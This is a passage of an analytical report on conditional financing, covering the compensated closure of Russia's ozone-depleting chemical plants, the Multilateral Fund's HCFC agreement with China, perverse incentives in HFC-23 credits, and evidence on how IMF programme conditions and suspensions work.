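The World Bank and the Russian government therefore negotiated a second scheme, the Special Initiative for ODS Production Closure. Donors and Russia agreed to it in Moscow in October 1998. The GEF paid $7.8 million of the roughly $26 million cost, down from a planned $8.5 million, and ten donor countries paid the rest. The money compensated seven chemical plants for closing permanently. Together, the plants could make 140,000 ODP tonnes of ozone-depleting substances a year. According to the news site edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, Russia had half the world's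 capacity to produce CFCs and halons in 1998.

The World Bank set out the order of payment in 1999:

- Independent experts would first review a detailed closure plan for the plants, along with procedures for monitoring and verification.
- The Russian government had to have a ban on ODS production in force before the grant could take effect.
- The Bank would pay 30% of the compensation once it had accepted signed agreements from all the producers.
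- It would pay the remaining 70% once independent verifiers had confirmed that all the production facilities had closed for good.

The last two conditions applied to all seven plants together, so if one had refused to sign or had kept a production line running, the other six would have waited for their money too. This gave each firm a reason to press the others. It also reduced the risk of paying six plants to close while the seventh expanded to take over their customers.

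The Bank also withheld most of the compensation until the plants had closed. According to edie, the seven firms received $17.3 million, about two-thirds of the scheme's total cost, after the closures were confirmed.

Production stopped in December 2000, and the plants closed permanently by mid-2001. The Bank verified the closures in July 2002, sent a monitoring mission in June 2003 and visited all seven plants again in July 2004. After the final payment, the Bank could still detect a restart through later visits, but it had no compensation left to withhold in response. The result lasted because the production capacity was gone.

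Russia missed its promised closing date by about six months, and the donors still paid. This was probably sensible, since they were paying for permanent closure and a six-month delay mattered little by comparison. But it also shows that the agreement's deadline was less strict than its requirement to close.

### How much of the fall did the money cause?

Russia's CFC consumption fell 41%, from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, in the first year after the parties made its funding conditional. The grants cannot have paid for this drop, because Russia and the World Bank did not sign the grant agreement until September 1996, and Arnest, the first factory the project converted, did not stop using CFCs until the middle of 1998. At most, the prospect of funding led some firms and officials to act early.

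In its 1999 progress report, the World Bank attributed the sharp falls in production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals since 1992 mainly to falling industrial output and the restructuring of the industries that used them. It gave phase-out programmes, including its own, a smaller role. One large aerosol plant in Kazan had converted on its own initiative, and several others had closed.

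The official figures also missed some of the trade. Werksman cites an estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled everything the EU was allowed to produce that year. At the August 1996 meeting, developing countries alleged that Russia was still exporting illegally to industrialised countries. They also said that it had sent 15,000 tonnes to developing countries, which was legal because of the loophole in the 1995 decision. Under the Protocol, a country's consumption is its production plus imports minus exports. If officials recorded an illegal export as legal, Russia's reported consumption would fall while the chemicals reached another country's market.

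In 2009, the GEF Evaluation Office tried to work out what would have happened without the funding. It had no comparison group, so it looked at whether consumption of ozone-depleting substances rose and fell with the economy. In Russia, the correlation between consumption and GDP was 0.98 from 1990 to 1996 (1 would be a perfect match). From 1997 to 2000, after the project had begun, it was −0.68, meaning that consumption tended to fall as GDP rose. The evaluators concluded that the GEF and other funders had ended the link between consumption and GDP.

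This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the second correlation rests on four yearly figures, too few to rule out chance. New Russian laws and government production quotas also took effect in the same years, and the method cannot separate their effects from those of the grants. But the laws depended partly on the funding. The project paid for almost all the work of developing Russia's ozone regulations, and the donors made the production ban a condition of the closure scheme.

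A number of companies in Russia and Ukraine failed the World Bank's test of financial health, refused to take it or never applied, but many of them later paid for their own conversion. The evaluators add that in some cases GEF money financed only 30% of a country's phase-out, while the agencies counted the whole phase-out as the project's result.

The project may have paid the firms it funded more than was necessary. The grant to Harmonia, an aerosol factory in Moscow, was based on an output of 20 million cans a year, four to five times what the factory was making. It also covered new buildings, a road and four railway wagons. The World Bank says few of the main beneficiaries would have survived without the project. If so, most of them would have stopped using CFCs anyway when they closed, and the money mainly saved jobs and modernised production.

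The case for the funding is strongest for the seven producers. In 1998 they were using only about a tenth of their capacity, so the collapse had left their factories mostly idle but intact. If the plants had stayed open, they could have supplied smugglers abroad and a home market that was recovering as the Russian economy began to grow again in 1999. The GEF evaluation reports that the closures were thought to have reduced illegal trade worldwide at the time.

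### Why did production double before the plants closed?

Russian factories doubled their output in the two years before donors paid them to shut. The World Bank's completion report gives Russian production as 14,196 ODP tonnes in 1998, 18,778 in 1999 and 28,975 in 2000.

Of the possible explanations for the rise in reported consumption after the project began, stockpiling has the most direct support. Russia's 1999 production quotas reduced the amount that plants could make for immediate use but included a separate allowance for chemicals that producers could store and sell to existing customers after the closure. Owners of refrigerators and fire-protection systems would still need supplies for repairs. The GEF Evaluation Office likewise attributes the rise to production and stocks for domestic use and export.

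Domestic repairs may not account for the whole increase. In 1999 and 2000, producers made about 19,400 ODP tonnes more than they would have at the 1998 rate. That would have covered more than seven years of Russian consumption at the 2,520 tonnes a year that the World Bank, in 1999, forecast for 2001. The comparison is rough, because halons deplete far more ozone per tonne than CFCs, so even a modest stock of them adds many ODP tonnes. But it suggests that the producers meant to sell some of the extra output to other buyers.

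Exports are the most likely addition, because neighbouring states still relied on Russian supplies and the rouble lost about 70% of its value against the dollar during 1998, which would have made Russian chemicals cheaper abroad. Producers facing a ban also had a strong incentive to sell what they could while it was still legal.

There is little evidence for the more troubling possibility that the firms raised output to get more compensation. The donors had assembled their money by October 1998, before the rise, and the World Bank measured the scheme's value for money against total capacity and 1995 output, so extra production in 2000 probably would not have increased the total payment. A firm might still have hoped for a larger share, but that is speculation.

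Whatever the motive, the payment terms did little to prevent the increase. Compensation depended on closing, so a plant could raise output until its last day without losing any of it, as long as it stayed within its quota. Also reducing payments to plants with high output in their final years would have removed some of the temptation.

The increase also improved the project's reported results. The World Bank credited the GEF with a share of the closed production proportional to its share of the cost, and measured that production by output in 2000. The GEF's share came to 8,611 ODP tonnes, nearly half of the project's total of 17,645. Using 1998 output would have put the GEF's share at about 4,200 tonnes and the total at about 13,250, below the project's original target of 15,354.

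### A plant that kept the equipment and the CFCs

Altaivitaminy, a pharmaceutical company in Siberia, made medical aerosols. The GEF spent about $820,000 on equipment that would let the company stop using CFCs. After long delays, the company installed the equipment but did not pay its share of the conversion costs. It then said that it would keep using CFCs for the time being and eventually switch to a different substitute from the one in the plan.

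In 2004 the World Bank's project team concluded that at least part of the spending was ineligible and that the Bank should recover it. Under the grant agreement, the claim was against the Russian government rather than the company. But the project closed in June 2004, so the Bank had no further project payments to reduce. It is unclear whether Russia repaid anything. In 2009 the GEF's evaluators described a Russian pharmaceutical company that had received CFC-free equipment but was still making inhalers with CFCs. This was probably Altaivitaminy, since the project had funded only one medical aerosol plant.

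The Bank concluded that funders should release grant money only as a firm completes its preparatory work and makes its own investment. At Altaivitaminy, the equipment had arrived before the company met its commitments.

Another weakness appeared near the end of the project, when a threat to withhold the remaining money would probably have had little effect on officials who were not trying to spend it. Russia used $52.4 million of its $60 million grant. The World Bank blames most of the shortfall on the natural resources ministry, which delayed routine approvals between 2001 and 2003 while sixteen approved projects waited for funding. The ministry had little to lose, since the money would have gone to repair firms around the country. The main factories had by then converted or closed.

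### Why the conditions worked on Russia

Russia could have left the Protocol after giving notice. Werksman suggests it stayed because leaving would have exposed it to trade restrictions and its weak economy depended on the goodwill of the industrialised countries. Russia repeatedly said it accepted the treaty's aims. The dispute was about time and money, which a fund can help with.

Russia had also admitted the problem before the deadline passed, so that violation was almost certain to be detected. The Committee could concentrate on getting a credible plan and better data. Victor observes that the Committee usually looked for ways to reach compliance rather than assign blame, and this suited a government that had asked for help.

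The producers also had little to gain from continuing. Donors paid about $26 million for 140,000 tonnes of capacity, or roughly 19 cents a kilogram, and the firms accepted because most of that capacity was idle. They used the money to develop new products, including substitutes for the chemicals they had stopped making. But the offer had to be large enough. In 1995 the Protocol's technical experts had predicted that Russia would still find it advantageous to produce the old chemicals, and that the GEF money then available would not cover a full switch to substitutes. Production ended only after the donors offered to compensate the producers directly.

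Russia had asked for up to five years beyond January 1996, and the actual timetable was close to that: its factories stopped making CFCs and halons for ordinary uses in December 2000. The parties had refused the extension but tolerated the delay, and in return they got yearly reports, export controls and the permanent closure of the plants.

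## What conditions do the ozone fund and the Global Environment Facility attach to their money?

Conditional funding under the Montreal Protocol had its clearest success, though one of its smallest, in getting developing countries to report baseline data. Every party has to report these figures on its past use of ozone-depleting substances, because later limits depend on them. Many developing countries had not done so by July 1994, when the Implementation Committee made a recommendation that led to a decision by the Meeting of the Parties, according to UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002). Victor writes that under this decision, a country would lose its money from the Multilateral Fund if it failed to report its baseline within a year of getting its national programme approved and its ozone office strengthened.

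Mauritania still sent no data. The Committee recommended withdrawing the country's status under Article 5 of the Protocol, which gives developing countries special treatment. Mauritania submitted the data within days, when a draft decision was about to go to the Meeting.

This was an easy case. The Fund usually paid for the work, outside consultants often did it, and the Protocol accepted estimates. The Secretariat could also see immediately who had not reported, so the chance of detection was close to 100%. Mauritania stood to lose both its grants and the longer phase-out timetable that comes with Article 5 status.

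Other countries had supplied data under less pressure. In 1993, before the threat existed, the Committee invited nine countries to explain their missing baseline data. Six came, and five of them brought the data or sent it shortly beforehand. Victor thinks the Fund's grants for collecting data did far more to improve reporting than the Committee did.

The threat applied only to baselines. A country risked no money if it failed to send its annual data, which show whether it is keeping to its limits. In 1995, about half the parties had not yet reported for 1993.

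A threat can also get a country to report data without making the data accurate. In 1995, five developing countries were officially classed as above the Article 5 threshold for consumption per person. Kuwait then said its halon data contained a typographical error, and Lebanon disputed the population statistics. Each correction brought the country back under the threshold. The corrections may have been right, but at the time the Committee pursued missing data, not suspicious data.

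### A $270 million agreement with China

Victor expected in 1996 that the parties would consider extending the funding conditions to the chemicals themselves once developing countries' limits took effect, and they later did. The Multilateral Fund's *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* covers HCFCs, substitutes for CFCs that do less damage to ozone. In it, the Committee promised China $270 million between 2011 and 2015. The Fund uses a template for these agreements, so China's terms are probably typical.

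China agreed to consume no more than 18,865 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in each of 2013 and 2014, and no more than 16,979 in 2015. These limits were about 2% lower than the Protocol's, so China could have broken the agreement while still complying with the Protocol.

Before the Executive Committee approves a tranche, China must show that it met the limit in every year for which data are due. An independent body must verify this unless the Committee waives the requirement. From 2012, China also had to confirm that it had an enforceable system of licences and quotas for HCFCs. All these conditions concern China's compliance with its limits.

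Other conditions concern project management. China must report on past work, submit a plan for the next year, and have spent more than 20% of the previous tranche. It needs approval to add or drop an activity costing more than $2.5 million or 20% of the last tranche, whichever is lower. These rules help prevent waste, but a country could meet or break them regardless of whether it stays within its HCFC limit. The spending rule may even encourage officials to spend quickly.

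The World Bank appoints a body to verify national consumption, which the government calculates from production records and official trade data. Inspectors also check a random sample of at least 5% of the production lines converted that year. This sample can show whether factories that took the money changed their equipment, but it would miss a factory that had neither applied for a grant nor appeared in the official records.

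The Committee was to consider each tranche at its last meeting of the year, before that year's consumption data were due. The table shows which limits it could have checked by then.

| Year | HCFC limit (ODP tonnes) | Tranche | Most recent limit the Committee could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | None | $127.0 million | None |
| 2012 | None | $32.9 million | None |
| 2013 | 18,865 | $37.8 million | None |
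| 2014 | 18,865 | $32.4 million | 2013 |
| 2015 | 16,979 | $39.9 million | 2014 |

On this schedule, the Committee would approve 73% of the money before it could check whether China had met any annual limit. It would approve the last tranche before it knew whether China had made the 10% cut due in 2015, the only actual reduction in the agreement. If China missed that cut, the Committee would have no tranche left to withhold. There were good reasons to pay early, since factories needed new equipment before they could stop using HCFCs.

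The Committee's remaining leverage came mostly from later agreements. The Protocol required developing countries to cut HCFCs by 35% by 2020 and by 67.5% by 2025. China's agreement left about 15,400 ODP tonnes of consumption eligible for future funding. If the Fund paid the same average rate for those tonnes as for the first ones, about $80 a kilogram, China could expect another $1.2 billion. A government that expected to negotiate for that much money would have reason to maintain a good record of compliance.

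### The penalty for exceeding the limit

If China misses a target, it loses its right to the scheduled funding. The Committee can restore the money on a new schedule once China has met the obligations that were due before the next tranche. The Committee may also reduce the grant by $160 for each ODP-weighted kilogram by which China exceeds the limit in any year.

The penalty is about twice the average payment for phasing out the same amount. An excess of 1% in 2013 could have cost China $30 million, and an excess of 9% could have cost it the entire grant.

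These penalties apply only if someone discovers the excess. HCFC-22, which made up most of China's HCFC consumption, has an ozone weighting of 0.055, so the penalty is $8.80 per actual kilogram. If inspectors had a one-in-ten chance of finding the excess, the expected penalty would be 88 cents per kilogram. The government would bear the penalty while the factory kept the profit, so the clause's effect depends on how well the government controls its own industry. Illegal production of CFC-11 in China later exposed this weakness.

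The reduction is also discretionary. The Committee discusses each case separately, and once it has decided a case, the same violation does not block later tranches. Discretion lets the Committee distinguish an accounting mistake from deliberate overproduction, but a government may expect to negotiate the penalty down. Examples of the Committee deducting money under this clause are hard to find. Countries may have stayed within their limits, or the Committee may have preferred to delay a tranche.

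### The Global Environment Facility's conditions

The GEF funds work under several environmental treaties. Its founding charter, the 1994 *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility*, lets the members of each treaty it formally serves decide which countries are eligible and what the money should achieve. When the GEF makes grants outside such an arrangement, the recipient country must at least belong to the treaty concerned.

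For ozone projects, the GEF also required ratification of the London Amendment, as it did in Poland's case. Ratification is easy to use as a condition because anyone can check it and a government can often meet it by passing a law. But it shows only that a country has accepted an obligation, so in the 1990s the GEF also made its ozone grants conditional on compliance with the Protocol, most visibly in Russia. Victor notes that by then the World Bank and some other international lenders had begun to require borrowers to comply with the environmental treaties that applied to them.

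Donors influence the GEF's conditions when they replenish the fund every four years. The GEF's *Draft Summary of Negotiations* (2025) sets out the latest package, which combines the money with a programming document and policy recommendations. A government negotiating its contribution can therefore also negotiate how the GEF will spend it.

The GEF controls individual projects separately. Under a policy the GEF adopted in 2014, its chief executive can cancel a large project that is not ready for final approval within 18 months of the Council's first approving it. Once a project is running, the agency in charge, such as the World Bank, can suspend payments if the recipient breaks the grant agreement, and can later cancel the rest of the grant. A cancellation usually means that a project has stalled. It is weak evidence of whether the country is keeping its treaty promises, so a count of cancelled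 grants would be a poor measure of how strictly the GEF enforces treaties.

### What happens when the donors pay too little?

Under Article 5 of the Protocol, a developing country can notify the Secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot meet its limits because the industrialised countries have not provided enough money or technology. The parties must consider the notice at their next Meeting. Until then, or for longer if they agree, nobody may use the noncompliance procedure against that country.

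So each side can make its own performance depend on the other's. If the Fund withholds a tranche because a country exceeded its limit, the country can reply that the Fund paid too little for it to comply. The parties then have to decide whether the underfunding or the excess came first. A country can also apply this pressure without sending a notice, by raising the issue when the parties negotiate new limits. In 2007 the parties agreed to speed up the phase-out of HCFCs on the understanding that the Fund would have enough money to meet all the agreed extra costs.

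Recent funding gives developing countries some support for this argument. The Protocol's technical panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million, between 41% and 57% of that estimate. The Ozone Secretariat describes the package as adequate, but reports that only $360 million is new contributions, with the other $335 million carried over from earlier years. The large carryover suggests that slow spending has been a constraint as well as a lack of donations, which weakens the case of a country that blames the donors.

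The Fund now also pays developing countries to cut their use of HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate but do not harm ozone. The parties added HFCs to the Protocol in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 91 countries have approved plans for the first stage, worth $174.5 million together, and that almost all parties have met their initial targets. The average plan is worth about $1.9 million. That is useful to a small ozone office, but the threat of losing it would hardly deter a government with a large industry to protect.

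The GEF has also had a difficult replenishment. Governments approved $3.9 billion for the four years from July 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Countries approve US$3.9bn funding package for environmental projects worldwide*. New pledges had raised the total to nearly $4.4 billion by late October, according to the GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. The previous replenishment, in 2022, raised about $5.3 billion.

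Countries may also fail to pay what they pledge. In the mid-1990s, Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of the Multilateral Fund's $119 million in arrears. They could say they were too poor to pay, but Italy and Portugal had also persistently failed to pay. Victor found that contributing to the Fund was the only significant obligation under the Protocol that had never come before the Implementation Committee. Donors did not want to reopen the question of whether contributions were binding. Pressing the three former Soviet states to pay might also have discouraged them from coming forward about their ozone problems.

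More recently, the United States withdrew its support from multilateral climate funds, including money it had already committed, according to IIED's *Putting pledges into practice*. These are different funds, but the episode shows that a change of government can undo a promise to pay. The Protocol has a procedure for cutting off a recipient that breaks its commitments, but no comparable procedure for a donor that fails to pay what it promised.

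### Paying factories to destroy their own waste gas

A payment for removing something can encourage people to make more of it. The best-known example in this field came from the carbon market, not from either fund. Factories that make HCFC-22 also produce a small amount of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, as an unwanted by-product. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories in developing countries could burn this gas and sell credits for the avoided emissions. Companies and governments in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own targets.

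One tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide and earned 11,700 credits. If credits sold for €10 each and a factory produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, every tonne of HCFC-22 would bring in about €3,500 from credits, on top of its price as a refrigerant. Wara (2007), in *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, calculated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. Buyers would pay more than €4 billion for reductions that would have cost less than €100 million if somebody had paid for the equipment directly.

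The scheme's administrators foresaw part of the problem. They restricted credits to factories that had been operating for several years, capped the amount of HCFC-22 that counted, and credited no more than 3 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. These rules removed the reason to build a factory just for the credits, but a factory that could generate less HFC-23 still had a reason not to. *Perverse Incentives under the Clean Development Mechanism* (Schneider 2011) found that some plants generated more HFC-23 when they could earn credits for it than when they could not.

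The evidence from Russia is stronger. Factories there earned credits under a related scheme. *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that the factories raised their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas earned extra credits. It is hard to think of another reason for a factory to make more of a gas that it then burns.

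In 2011 the administrators of the Clean Development Mechanism cut the waste allowance from 3% to 1%. The European Union, the main market for the credits, stopped accepting them in 2013. The Kigali Amendment later required countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Compliance is still uncertain because, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the emissions countries report still do not match those scientists infer from atmospheric measurements. In November 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asking for more scientific work.

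The Multilateral Fund avoided the worst of this problem in its agreement with China. It fixed the amount of HCFC consumption eligible for funding in advance, and China gave up any claim to money for consumption above its final limit, so expanding a factory would not have earned China a larger grant. The carbon credits, by contrast, rewarded each extra tonne of waste gas at a price far above the cost of destroying it.

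### Victor's objections to withholding money

Victor supported modest conditions but warned against relying on them. He pointed out that they are useless against countries that draw nothing from the fund, several of which were late with their annual data. Israel is a recent example of such a country. The Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations* records that Israel reported itself for exceeding its 2024 limit on HCFCs by 4.33 ODP tonnes, but the Multilateral Fund had no grant to withhold because Israel does not count as a developing country under the Protocol. A self-reported excess that small probably needed no threat, but a larger and deliberate one would have needed something other than a threat to withhold money.

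He also called conditionality a blunt instrument for governments that are trying to comply and failing. The 1994 rule on baseline data addressed this by giving countries time, and Victor suggested a delay of two or three years for annual data. China's agreement went further by making the penalty proportional to the excess and letting China win the funding back. But dishonest governments can also use the discretion that protects honest ones to argue for leniency.

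Victor worried most that harsh conditions could drive important countries to make and use ozone-depleting substances outside the treaty. Many developing countries had joined to avoid the Protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders, and they resisted a stronger noncompliance procedure because they weren't sure how they would meet their obligations. A Thai official opening a later meeting of the parties also complained that donors were increasingly using the money to make developing countries do more than the treaty required. China's agreement did set terms slightly stricter than the Protocol's, but China accepted them in return for $270 million.

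No country has left the Protocol over lost funding. Mauritania responded by sending its data, and China stayed and took the money. This is only weak evidence against Victor's worry, because the Fund asked little of Mauritania and paid China most of its grant early. The trade restrictions also made leaving expensive. The parties to a treaty without such restrictions would have to be more careful about how much money they threatened to withhold, since a country that lost its payments would have less reason to stay.

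## How often do IMF conditions and suspended loans work?

The IMF has cut off funding to countries hundreds of times, whereas the Multilateral Fund has done so too rarely to provide many examples of what happens next.

Sri Lanka's current programme shows how the IMF decides whether to pay. In March 2023 the IMF's Executive Board approved a loan of about $3 billion over four years. IMF staff then reviewed Sri Lanka's progress, and the Board released more money each time it accepted a review.

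IMF staff and Sri Lanka's government reached agreement on the seventh review in October 2026. According to Daily FT's *IMF reaches staff-level agreement; $ 345 m tranche hinges on 2027 Budget* (2026), the IMF's Board would approve the next instalment only after the finance minister had presented parliament with a 2027 budget that fitted the programme. The IMF calls such a step a prior action, and it is the strictest kind of condition because the government has to act before it gets the money. The IMF also wanted to confirm that other international lenders were contributing and that Sri Lanka was making enough progress restructuring its debts.

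Quantitative performance criteria are numerical targets that a borrower must meet by a set date. Sri Lanka met its targets for the end of June 2026 except the one for net international reserves, which is roughly the foreign currency a central bank holds minus what it owes. Daily FT's *Govt. says IMF review shows economy stable* (2026) reports that the deputy finance minister admitted the miss and blamed it mainly on the crisis in the Middle East.

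Structural benchmarks are reforms of laws or institutions, usually with a deadline. They are not binding, so IMF staff can recommend payment if they think the government has made enough progress overall. Xinhua's *IMF approves 340 mln USD disbursement to Sri Lanka* (2026) reports that the IMF judged Sri Lanka's performance broadly satisfactory, although its reforms had slowed. On 2 December the IMF's Board completed the review and released about $340 million.

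The table also draws on the previous review, which the IMF (2026) completed in May.

| Type of condition | Example from Sri Lanka in 2026 | Result | What happens after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Restore fuel and electricity prices that cover costs (May); present a suitable budget (December) | Met | The Board does not complete the review |
| Quantitative performance criterion | Hold enough net reserves at the end of June | Missed | The review stops unless the Board grants a waiver |
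| Continuous performance criterion | Build up no new arrears on foreign debts; add no import restrictions | Both broken (May) | The review stops unless the Board grants a waiver |
| Structural benchmark | Carry out reforms by set dates | Most met or late (May) | The staff judge whether progress is sufficient |

The IMF therefore paid Sri Lanka twice in 2026, although the country had missed at least one numerical or continuous condition each time. The prior actions may have mattered more, since the government raised fuel and electricity prices before the Board voted, even though such increases are unpopular.

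By December the IMF had paid out about $2.7 billion of the $3 billion. The government says it will meet the reserves target before the programme ends in 2027, but the Board has only about a tenth of the loan left to withhold if the government misses it.

### How far can a waiver stretch?

A waiver lets the Board complete a review even though the borrower has missed a binding condition. This makes sense when the miss is small or the government has already corrected it. But the Board may also waive a very large miss, as it did for Argentina under the roughly $20 billion programme it approved in April 2025.

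Argentina missed its reserves target at the first review, in July 2025. The IMF's Board granted a waiver and paid $2 billion, according to MercoPress (2026). Argentina then missed the December 2025 target by $10 billion, according to Buenos Aires Herald's *IMF pushes for tax reform and faster reserve buildup* (2026). It asked for another waiver and for the IMF to adjust the June 2026 targets to account for the shortfall. In May 2026 the Board completed the review and released about $1 billion.

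The IMF's *Argentina Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) gives the case for paying Argentina despite a missed target. Argentina had met its budget targets and most of its structural benchmarks, and the staff attributed the miss largely to Argentines buying dollars before the October elections. The government had also changed its policy in the direction the IMF wanted. Since the start of 2026, the central bank had bought about $7.5 billion under a new programme of daily purchases. But adjusting the next target to allow for the last miss also reduces the penalty for missing a target.

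The IMF had another reason to keep paying. Argentina owed it more than $57 billion, over a third of all the money the IMF had outstanding, and could not borrow on international debt markets. Withholding $1 billion might have put repayment of a far larger sum at risk. How much this influenced the Board is unclear, but a lender in that position has a weaker threat than its rules suggest. The Board was due to vote on another instalment of about $900 million in early December 2026, according to The Rio Times' *IMF and Argentina Agree on Four Measures* (2026).

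### How many programmes break down?

In *Unimplementable by design*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2021) followed 668 programmes that the IMF approved between 1980 and 2009. Compliance problems interrupted 371 of them (56%), and 241 of those never resumed.

The IMF does stop paying, unlike many of the aid donors that Svensson studied. But an interruption also means that the threat of suspension failed to secure compliance. Suspension itself had modest success in restoring compliance. Only 130 of the 371 interrupted programmes, about 35%, resumed, and some of these did so after the IMF and the borrower had renegotiated the conditions.

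Reinsberg and colleagues identified interruptions by comparing the date each review was due with the date the Board completed it. They allowed a delay of 90 days for Stand-By loans, which are reviewed more often, and 180 days for the other main types. A longer delay counted as a temporary interruption, and a review the Board never completed counted as a permanent one. They did not count an interruption if a new programme replaced the old one within the same 90 or 180 days.

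A review can be late for reasons other than a government breaking its promises. Reinsberg and colleagues cite Mecagni's study of 51 interruptions in 36 programmes for low-income countries between 1986 and 1994. In 33 cases the government had failed to carry out agreed policies. In ten the government had broken down, and in the other eight it disagreed with the IMF about what to do next. A programme without interruptions does not prove compliance either, since the Board may have waived any conditions the borrower missed.

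Some earlier researchers used undisbursed money instead, counting a programme as a failure if the country drew less than about 75% of the loan. This is a poor measure because countries may stop borrowing when they no longer need the money. Suppose a copper exporter arranges a $1 billion loan in four equal instalments, and the price of copper doubles after the second. If the country leaves the other $500 million undrawn, the programme counts as a failure even though the country met every condition. The measure can also miss failures, because a country that does not meet the conditions can still draw the full loan if it receives waivers.

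The count depends on how interruptions are defined. In a second study, *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis extended the period to 2015 and found 512 interruptions among 763 programmes. That is 141 more interruptions but only 95 more programmes, so they must have classified some of the earlier programmes differently. The share with any interruption is 56% in the first study and 67% in the second. The share that never resumed differs less, at 36% and 38%.

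### Do the conditions themselves cause the failures?

Reinsberg and colleagues argue that many programmes are impossible to carry out from the start. The IMF department responsible for a region drafts the programme, and other departments then add conditions on the policies they care about. Staff who worked on programmes told interviewers and evaluators that the IMF rewarded tough programmes over realistic ones and that a failed programme did little harm to anyone's reputation. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's official historian later said nobody had expected the country to meet them all. Governments sign anyway because they need the money and expect the IMF to waive some of the conditions they miss.

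To test this, they compared the number of binding conditions in a programme's first year with whether the programme permanently broke down. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of conditions was associated with an increase of at least 2.4% in the likelihood of a breakdown. This comparison can mislead, because the IMF may give the longest lists to the governments it trusts least, or shorten them for governments likely to fail. So they also looked at how conditions varied with the number of countries borrowing from the IMF at the time, and compared countries that usually get many conditions with countries that usually get few. This raised the estimate to at least 11.5%.

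In the study of 763 programmes, structural conditions, such as privatising a state company or ending price controls, made interruptions more likely. Numerical targets for the budget or the money supply had no significant effect. A government can meet a budget target in several ways and reverse an unpopular cut later. Privatisation is harder to undo, and it hurts a particular group that may be able to block it.

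In Reinsberg and colleagues' model, a programme with no structural conditions has a 40.4% chance of at least one interruption, and a programme with 43, the highest number in the sample, has an 88.8% chance. The effect in a typical programme is much smaller than these percentages suggest, because interrupted programmes had on average about 1.5 binding conditions on privatisation, prices and the public sector combined, compared with 0.9 in the others. The researchers predicted each programme's conditions from those in other programmes that the same regional department began that year. A regional crisis could lead to both more conditions and more interruptions, although they tried to control for this.

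How well the result applies today is also uncertain, because after 2009 the IMF stopped using structural reforms as binding performance criteria. It can still require them as prior actions, but a government that misses an ordinary structural benchmark no longer needs a waiver.

### Domestic politics and powerful friends

Other researchers put more weight on politics inside the borrowing country, which Ivanova and colleagues saw as the main reason for failures. Mecagni traced broken promises to political events, economic shocks and natural disasters rather than to the programme's design. Dreher found that disbursements often stop before elections, when a government has most to fear from raising taxes or cutting subsidies.

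Neither study by Reinsberg and colleagues found a significant link between elections and interruptions. This does not necessarily contradict Dreher, who measured how much money a country left undrawn each year, whereas Reinsberg and colleagues recorded only whether an election took place while a programme was running. Many programmes that last three or four years include an election, so this is a poor test of whether trouble starts in the months before the vote. In their first study, low and falling foreign reserves predicted a permanent breakdown, which suggests that some programmes failed because governments ran short of foreign currency.

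Another explanation is that powerful shareholders protect their allies. The United States and other rich countries have the most influence over the IMF's decisions. Stone argues that they use this influence to shorten the punishment of countries they favour, which then have less reason to comply. *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* reports that countries aligned with Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with looser conditions.

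Reinsberg and colleagues checked for favouritism by testing whether temporary membership of the UN Security Council, or how often a country voted with the United States in the General Assembly, predicted an interruption. Neither did in either of their samples. They suggest that geopolitics may affect which conditions a country gets more than how well it carries them out.

These two studies could easily miss the kind of protection Stone describes. They record whether a programme stopped and whether it restarted, but not how long the borrower waited for its money. They also adjust for the number of conditions and the use of waivers, two of the main ways the IMF could favour an ally. If allies get fewer conditions and more waivers, comparing them only with countries that have similar numbers of both will hide much of the advantage. Favouritism therefore remains plausible, though neither study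 confirms it.

These explanations can all apply to the same programme. A government may agree to an unrealistic list of conditions because it needs the money, miss some of them when an election approaches, and avoid suspension because it has an ally on the Board.

### What does a suspension cost the borrower?

A government whose IMF loan is suspended loses the next instalment, but it would have had to repay that money. Suppose it expected to borrow $1 billion from the IMF at 4%, and private lenders would charge it 9%. If it can still borrow from them, losing the IMF loan costs it $50 million a year in extra interest.

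A suspension may cost a government more through its effect on other lenders than through the loss of the IMF loan itself. An IMF loan usually covers only part of what a country in crisis needs, and investors treat a programme as evidence that the government's policies are sound. Some regional funds also lend only to countries that have an agreement with the IMF. If a suspension raised the interest rate on $20 billion of the government's other borrowing by half a percentage point, it would pay another $100 million a year, twice the cost of losing the loan.

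Reinsberg and colleagues estimated that a country's rating among institutional investors fell by about 1.8 points, or 27% of a standard deviation, when its programme broke down permanently. Temporary interruptions had no detectable effect on ratings. Using monthly data for 30 emerging economies, they also found that interest rates on a country's bonds rose relative to those on American bonds after an interruption. This rise was brief and only weakly statistically significant, so the half-point increase in the example may be too high.

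Earlier studies reached mixed results. Edwards found that foreign investment in shares and bonds fell after suspensions in 106 developing countries between 1979 and 1995. Bird and Rowlands found no significant effect on capital flows, but they identified suspensions by the undisbursed share of the loan, which would have made an effect harder to detect. Bad economic news can itself cause a government both to miss its targets and to lose investors. Reinsberg and colleagues adjusted for the country's rating when the programme began and, in further tests, for growth and inflation, but could not fully separate the effect of the suspension from that of the problems that led to it.

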